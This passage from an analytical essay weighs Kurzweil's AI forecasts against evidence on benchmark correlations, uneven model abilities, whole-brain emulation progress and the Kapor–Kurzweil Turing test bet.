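Joining specialist programs had not produced anything similar. A chess engine produces moves, a cell classifier produces labels and a missile computer produces coordinates. For two programs to use each other's results, someone has to write a translation between them. Ten programs form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Someone also has to decide which program handles each new problem, and many problems don't fit any of them. Text largely removes the need for separate translations, because people already use language to state problems and answers in every field.

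A model that is already general can still benefit from specialist programs, calling a calculator or a chess engine much as a person would. The third premise therefore holds better if the order on Kurzweil's ladder is reversed, with the broad system first and the narrow tools added later. General-purpose models did arrive within the period he gave for level 4, which is evidence that he forecast well but not that general intelligence came from accumulating narrow skills.

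GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how broad these models have become. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on the game-like environments of ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI, the model can also fill in online forms, analyse scientific data, build a website and test whether the site works. In October, the news agency AFP reported that an engineer, Carter Church, had used it to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

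No narrow system has a record like this. A chess engine, for example, can't also decipher old letters. The ARC-AGI-3 result is particularly relevant because Chollet's approach was meant to reward learning rather than stored skill, though OpenAI knew what kind of puzzle to prepare for.

### Whether the skills rise together

If a model's skills have a common source, models that do well on one test should do well on others. Krakauer found that they do. The sample was small, but larger studies broadly agree.

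Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests chosen to cover reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. They expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

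Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the general factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", because the models might be displaying learned knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and similar tests tend to produce similar scores, so the results may overstate the factor's strength. Larger models scored higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54), but most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

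The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on about 15 benchmarks and found a typical correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that comparing old models with new ones raises these figures.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put models and benchmarks on one scale. As Epoch AI explains, the expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

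expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88 per cent. The method finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took both tests.

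Ho and colleagues found that capability rose in roughly a straight line over time, although their method wasn't given any dates. Epoch AI says the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses this method, now combines 41 benchmarks. The evidence for a single scale is that the predicted scores match the real ones well. The index itself can't prove that such a scale exists, because the method assumes one.

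In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for the combinations of benchmarks that accounted for most of the variation between models, without assuming a single scale. The first combination accounted for about half of the total variation.

| Analysis | Data | Variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | The same | 77% |
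| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a few similar tests will produce a larger common factor than many different ones. For the third row, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date, then kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The common factor shrank but remained large, so newer models being better than older ones doesn't fully explain it.

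Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides how models specialise. Once he removed it, 7 of the 10 correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this would happen with any set of models, because all five tests contributed almost equally to the factor. What remains of a model's five scores must therefore add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation close to −0.25. His better evidence is that two hard reasoning tests were still positively correlated with each other after he removed the factor, as were a coding test and a test of school arithmetic.

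A common factor doesn't explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In what it calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability improves performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve all of them.

The second-largest factor in its data slightly supports the contingent explanation. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on this factor, which reflected strength at agentic computer tasks and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this didn't also make its models of that time exceptional at mathematics. But the factor was only borderline significant, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

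If the contingent explanation is right, Kurzweil's accumulation would be happening after all, inside one network, as companies added skills one at a time. Such a model could become extremely useful, but it would do worst at tasks nobody had thought to train it for, and general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar environments. The early success of text prediction and the results from ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the contingent explanation is at most partly right.

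### An uneven ability profile

High correlations between skills don't mean a model is equally good at all of them. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 at mathematics, and 5, 15 and 25 at planning research. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the gap between the two skills grows from 15 points to 55.

Real models have uneven abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the Epoch index for mathematics and 164 on one for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which had a near-perfect mathematics score, got 72.6 per cent on a test of using ordinary computer programs.

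The gaps are larger on everyday professional work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own offices and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models averaged 65 per cent, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They suggest that benchmark scores look better because researchers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and design them to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing them with people. They also suggest that some developers train models for the tests.

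In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were almost level on the Epoch index. The index's single score hid a difference that would matter to an employer. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. The tasks came from one small organisation, so results might differ for other kinds of work.

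In a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier", OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own research. Its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked, and on open-ended ones. Mathematics problems are verifiable, and so are ciphers, because a correct decipherment turns nonsense into readable text. AlphaZero's training also relied on checkable results, which are missing when nobody can reliably judge whether a research plan was good.

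Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and that skill at verifiable tasks partly carries over to them. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Both positions could be right, because models could improve quickly at open-ended work while the gap still widened. OpenAI's figures fit both, since success doubled in seven months but varied greatly between kinds of task.

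Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, thinks uneven abilities don't rule out general intelligence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. The definition leaves out physical work and most complete jobs. He also finds that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer appear as simple errors.

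### When one success is better evidence

A general-purpose model's success on one test is better evidence of other abilities than a chess engine's win, because such models' scores on different tests tend to be correlated. With Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68, a model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark would have about a 97 per cent chance of being above average on a benchmark in another category. The same calculation gave a strong chess player a 69 per cent chance of above-average fluid reasoning. The average here is for language models, not people, and the model's chance would be lower among models released at the same time.

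As with chess, this advantage disappears if developers trained the model specifically for the task or if it had already seen the answer. A success also counts for less if a person did the difficult part.

How people hear about a success also matters. More than a billion people use AI, so some will get remarkable results even from an unreliable model, and they are more likely to publish those than their failures. This is much less of a problem when someone chooses the tasks in advance, as Epoch AI did with its own work. If nobody had published a solution to the Napoleonic letter, GPT-6 Astra can't have memorised one, so decoding it is better evidence than a high score on an old test. But we don't know how many other letters people gave the model without success.

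## Whether these successes support brain emulation

Deep Blue, the early cell counters and the terrain-matching missiles copied nothing from a brain. Deep Blue's engineers combined search with hand-tuned chess knowledge, Wallace Coulter's machine sorted cells by the electrical pulses they produced, and the missiles' TERCOM system subtracted one row of terrain heights from another. These successes therefore don't directly support conclusion D, that machines will reach general intelligence by copying the brain.

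These successes may even count slightly against D. Each time engineers match a human skill without emulating the brain, it becomes a little more plausible that they could match the rest that way too. But a supporter of emulation can reply that these three tasks happened to have shortcuts, and that the brain is the only working example for the remaining skills. The successes are about equally likely on either view, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

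Kurzweil conceded much of this in his talk *The Singularity*, from about 2001, when he said that the brain's methods are "quite different than many of the methods used in contemporary artificial intelligence". If so, AI's successes at that time couldn't show that the brain's methods work in machines. He made an exception for his own field, pattern recognition, whose methods he thought were similar to the brain's. Neural networks that classify blood cells belong to that field, and they offer the best case for a link between these successes and brain emulation.

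### What convolutional networks borrowed

From the late 1950s, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing the cats simple patterns. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, called complex cells, also responded to an edge at one angle but still responded if the edge moved slightly. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

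The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a network for recognising handwritten characters that he described in 1980. In a simplified version, a row of five points has brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Subtracting each point from the one to its right gives 0, 0, 1, 0, where the 1 marks the edge, as a simple cell would. If the edge moves one place to the right, the result is 0, 0, 0, 1. Keeping only the larger number from each pair of results gives 0, 1 in both cases, so this second stage detects the edge wherever it falls within the pair, as a complex cell would. Fukushima stacked several such pairs of stages, so that later ones responded to larger shapes and tolerated larger shifts.

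In the late 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained networks with a similar layout by backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection accordingly. The convolutional networks later trained to recognise leukaemia cells descend from this work.

Kurzweil considered this kind of borrowing an early stage of reverse engineering. His example in Scientific American was speech recognition, in which engineers had copied the brain's first steps in processing sound. Convolutional networks are a stronger example because they became widely useful.

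The engineers who developed convolutional networks borrowed only a few ideas about the early stages of vision: detectors that each look at a small area, the same detectors repeated across the image, and layers that become steadily more tolerant of changes in the image. Backpropagation, the method used to train these networks, did not come from studying the cortex. Thousands of detectors in a convolutional network share the same connection strengths, and nobody knows of a mechanism in the brain that could keep so many connections identical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) rates models on scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation. Typical artificial networks rate lowest for variety of cell types, because they have only one, and for timing, because they do not model time.

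Later image systems did without some of the borrowed ideas. DINOv2 and ViT-B/16, both in the blood-cell tests, are transformers, networks that can relate any patch of an image to any other from the first layer. They classify images about as well as convolutional networks when they have enough training data. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery helped engineers get started, but it wasn't necessary even for vision, and it didn't show them how to handle planning or language.

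### What an emulation needs

Copying a brain's detailed structure requires much more than a few good ideas from neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the requirements in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop at Oxford. They distinguished emulating a brain from merely simulating its results, a distinction Rapaport later used. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it had none.

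Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. The engineers would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. This assumes scale separation, meaning that details below some level can be ignored. For example, a program can imitate an old computer by reproducing the operations on its stored bits, without simulating the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain has no such level.

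"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" lists eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation, from abstract modules at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. Most participants in the workshop that led to the paper thought an emulation would need a level between 4, which represents the individual pulses of neurons, and 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Ordinary artificial neural networks are at level 3.

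At those levels, an emulation has five main requirements:

- A scan of the whole brain. The workshop's consensus was that each measured point should be about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
- A wiring map. Software has to follow every neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses and identify its type.
- Models of neurons and synapses, with the right strengths and timings for each.
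- Enough computing power to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.
- Validation against the original brain's activity and behaviour. One test would be to train an animal before scanning its brain, then check whether the emulation remembers the training.

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would contain roughly a billion trillion points of that size. At two bytes each, the scan would fill about two billion terabytes.

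### Maps and models so far

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing individual synapses | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several worms | Zigzag crawling, simple responses to the senses |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished in 2025 | Holding position in moving water, some eye-movement signals |
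| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord of a male, with about 166,000 neurons | Activity in the feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Some responses of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | No human behaviour, only tests of whether computers can run models that large |

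The most encouraging result comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used a newly completed map of a female fly's brain to build a model with more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge and sends a pulse when its charge reaches a threshold. For example, a neuron might keep 80 per cent of its charge at each step and fire at 10. With an input of 3 units a step, its charge would rise through 3, 5.4, 7.3 and 8.9, and it would fire at the fifth step. With only 1.5 units a step, its charge would never get above 7.5, so it would never fire.

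The map supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and earlier work predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Shiu's team then had to fit only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same everywhere. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce the right level of activity in a neuron that helps extend its feeding tube. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, the model made 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and about 91 per cent were correct. Researchers could test a prediction that a particular neuron was necessary for a behaviour, for instance, by silencing that neuron in living flies.

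This is good evidence that a wiring map carries a lot of information about what a brain does. But getting 91 per cent of those predictions right is much less than reproducing 91 per cent of a fly's behaviour. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the model's are silent unless something stimulates them. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the effects of chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave, and it has no body. Other groups have simulated detailed fly bodies that walk and fly, but one of the most advanced learned to do so using an ordinary artificial neural network rather than the fly's own wiring.

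The roundworm shows how much a map of a brain's wiring can leave out. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published their wiring in 1986, but nearly forty years later models reproduced only a few of its behaviours. When one team stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often did not travel as the wiring suggested, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function directly from structure is still unsolved.

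The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The results, published in 2025, let researchers compare what neurons do with how they connect. But the map covers only about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and by January 2025 people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of its outgoing nerve fibres. Another team trained an artificial network on recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new images. That team used no wiring map, so the network is a simulation of the cortex, not an emulation.

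Recording neural activity is harder to scale up than mapping the brain. No method has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells and pulses. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons but take only two images a second, too few to catch every pulse. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't resolve individual cells much more than a millimetre deep. For mammals, researchers will have to work out what most neurons do from dead tissue, which makes the worm's lesson especially important.

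Mapping has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish maps cost about $100 per neuron. Much of the improvement comes from AI programs that trace neurons through microscope images, a task quite similar to recognising blood cells. This is the clearest way narrow AI has helped emulation, but it is help from a laboratory tool, not evidence that copying a brain will produce intelligence. Even at $100 per neuron, a map of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's.

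Computing power is closer to what emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models of all a mouse's neurons would need about 100 trillion calculations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single advanced chip can run that many calculations but doesn't have enough memory, so the work would have to be split across many chips, and moving data between them would become a bottleneck.

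Researchers have no agreed standard for validating brain models. A model can match recorded activity with the wrong synapse strengths, because different combinations of strengths can produce the same pattern. Accurate predictions of what happens when someone silences or stimulates a neuron are better evidence, and such predictions are one of the strengths of the fly model.

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) estimated when the first human emulation would arrive by running many scenarios with randomly varied funding, scanning and computing. It found a significant chance of arrival before 2064 if emulation is feasible at all. No amount of funding or computing would help if scale separation failed.

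### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil expected brain research to move much faster than it has. In Scientific American, he predicted that by around 2020 a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. That estimate still looks reasonable for a simple model. Applying Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for a mouse neuron to 86 billion human neurons gives between 26 and 344 million billion.

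The price forecast was too optimistic. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, which went on sale for $699 in 2020, could do about 30 trillion standard calculations a second, nearly 700 times too few. That shortfall would amount to a delay of about nine years if performance for a given price doubled every year, as Kurzweil assumed, or nearly nineteen if it doubled every two years. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use would narrow the gap but not close it.

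Kurzweil also predicted that by the third decade of the century we would be able to make complete maps of everything in the human brain that matters for computation. The decade isn't over, but this forecast is almost certain to fail. Starting from one cubic millimetre in late 2026, researchers would have to double the mapped volume about every ten weeks to finish a human brain by the end of 2030. Kurzweil answered such arithmetic by pointing to the Human Genome Project, which looked hopeless at first but finished on time because sequencing capacity doubled every year. Brain mapping has improved more slowly. The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 over almost forty years, halving about every five years. Progress has been uneven, though. The average time people spent correcting each fly neuron fell from 11.2 hours in a 2018 project to 19 minutes in a later one, so another sudden improvement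 is possible.

His best-known date is 2029. He expected that by then the software of intelligence would be largely mastered and a computer would have passed the Turing test. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September that he stood by his forecast for around 2029.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The bet appears to be still open. Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), concerns this bet. The combined forecast of the 525 people who have answered it gave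 a pass an 85 per cent chance.

A machine has already passed a shorter version of the Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people for five-minute text conversations. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

| Machine | How often judges took it for the person |
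|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play the same character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with minimal instructions | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the half expected from guessing, so they found it more convincing than the real people. GPT-4.5 was playing a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Adding this character doubled its score without making the model any more capable, which suggests that the test depended heavily on manner. Judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12 per cent of games. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness, not a direct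 test of intelligence, and note that longer tests might be more demanding.

In June 2026, Rao reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two language models had done so, but that report alone does not settle the bet. The rules, published as *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), leave the detailed procedure to a committee. They require three judges, who each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and compare well with the people when the judges rank them. In two hours, a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the other party something new or ask it to work through an unfamiliar problem. A pass would therefore be much better evidence of general intelligence than five minutes of small talk, though the test would still reward a computer for pretending to be human.

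Kurzweil has also been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014, some people claimed that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed. According to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. This was fair-minded, since accepting the claim would have helped him win the bet.

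### The right date by the wrong route

If a language model passes under those rules by 2029, Kurzweil will win, but not for the main reason he gave. He expected reverse engineering of the brain to make human-level programs possible. General-purpose models came instead from training large networks to predict text, and their developers needed neither a brain scan nor working models of the brain's regions. His win would therefore not be evidence that reverse engineering the brain leads to human-level programs.

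Besides brain research, Kurzweil based his forecast on the argument that rapidly growing computing power would make human-level AI possible. These models needed enormous amounts of computing power, but companies didn't have to wait for a $1,000 computer to match a brain, because they could spend far more than that on data centres. This helps explain how the date for AI could hold up although the price forecast failed.

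Kapor doubted that a machine could learn enough from scanned books and other printed matter, because people learn mainly from experience and only supplement it with reading. Language models have since learned far more from text than his argument would suggest. But he could still be right that a careful judge would notice a machine's lack of experience within two hours.

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that neural networks also partly vindicate his view of how to reach machine intelligence. He favoured these loosely brain-like methods when many researchers did not, and he was right about their promise. This gives some support to the version of the thesis that involves copying the brain's working principles, if those principles can be very broad.

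These successes give brain emulation little further support. Kurzweil treated neural networks and copying the brain as separate approaches, so he can hardly count the success of neural networks as a success for copying the brain. The transformers behind today's language models also owe more to work on machine translation than to neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues use a model trained on a diary as an example of something that is not an emulation. Language models also copy what brains produce, by learning from human writing, so by the same standard they are not emulations either.

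None of this shows that emulation is impossible. A sufficiently faithful copy of a human brain would presumably be as generally intelligent as the original, and the fly model is an advance towards copying small brains. But according to D, machines will become generally intelligent by copying the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted their estimates to help assess the risk that artificial intelligence would overtake emulation, and since 2008 artificial intelligence has moved well ahead. A full human emulation might now come only after machines based on little knowledge of the brain have become generally intelligent, perhaps with those machines doing much of the brain mapping.
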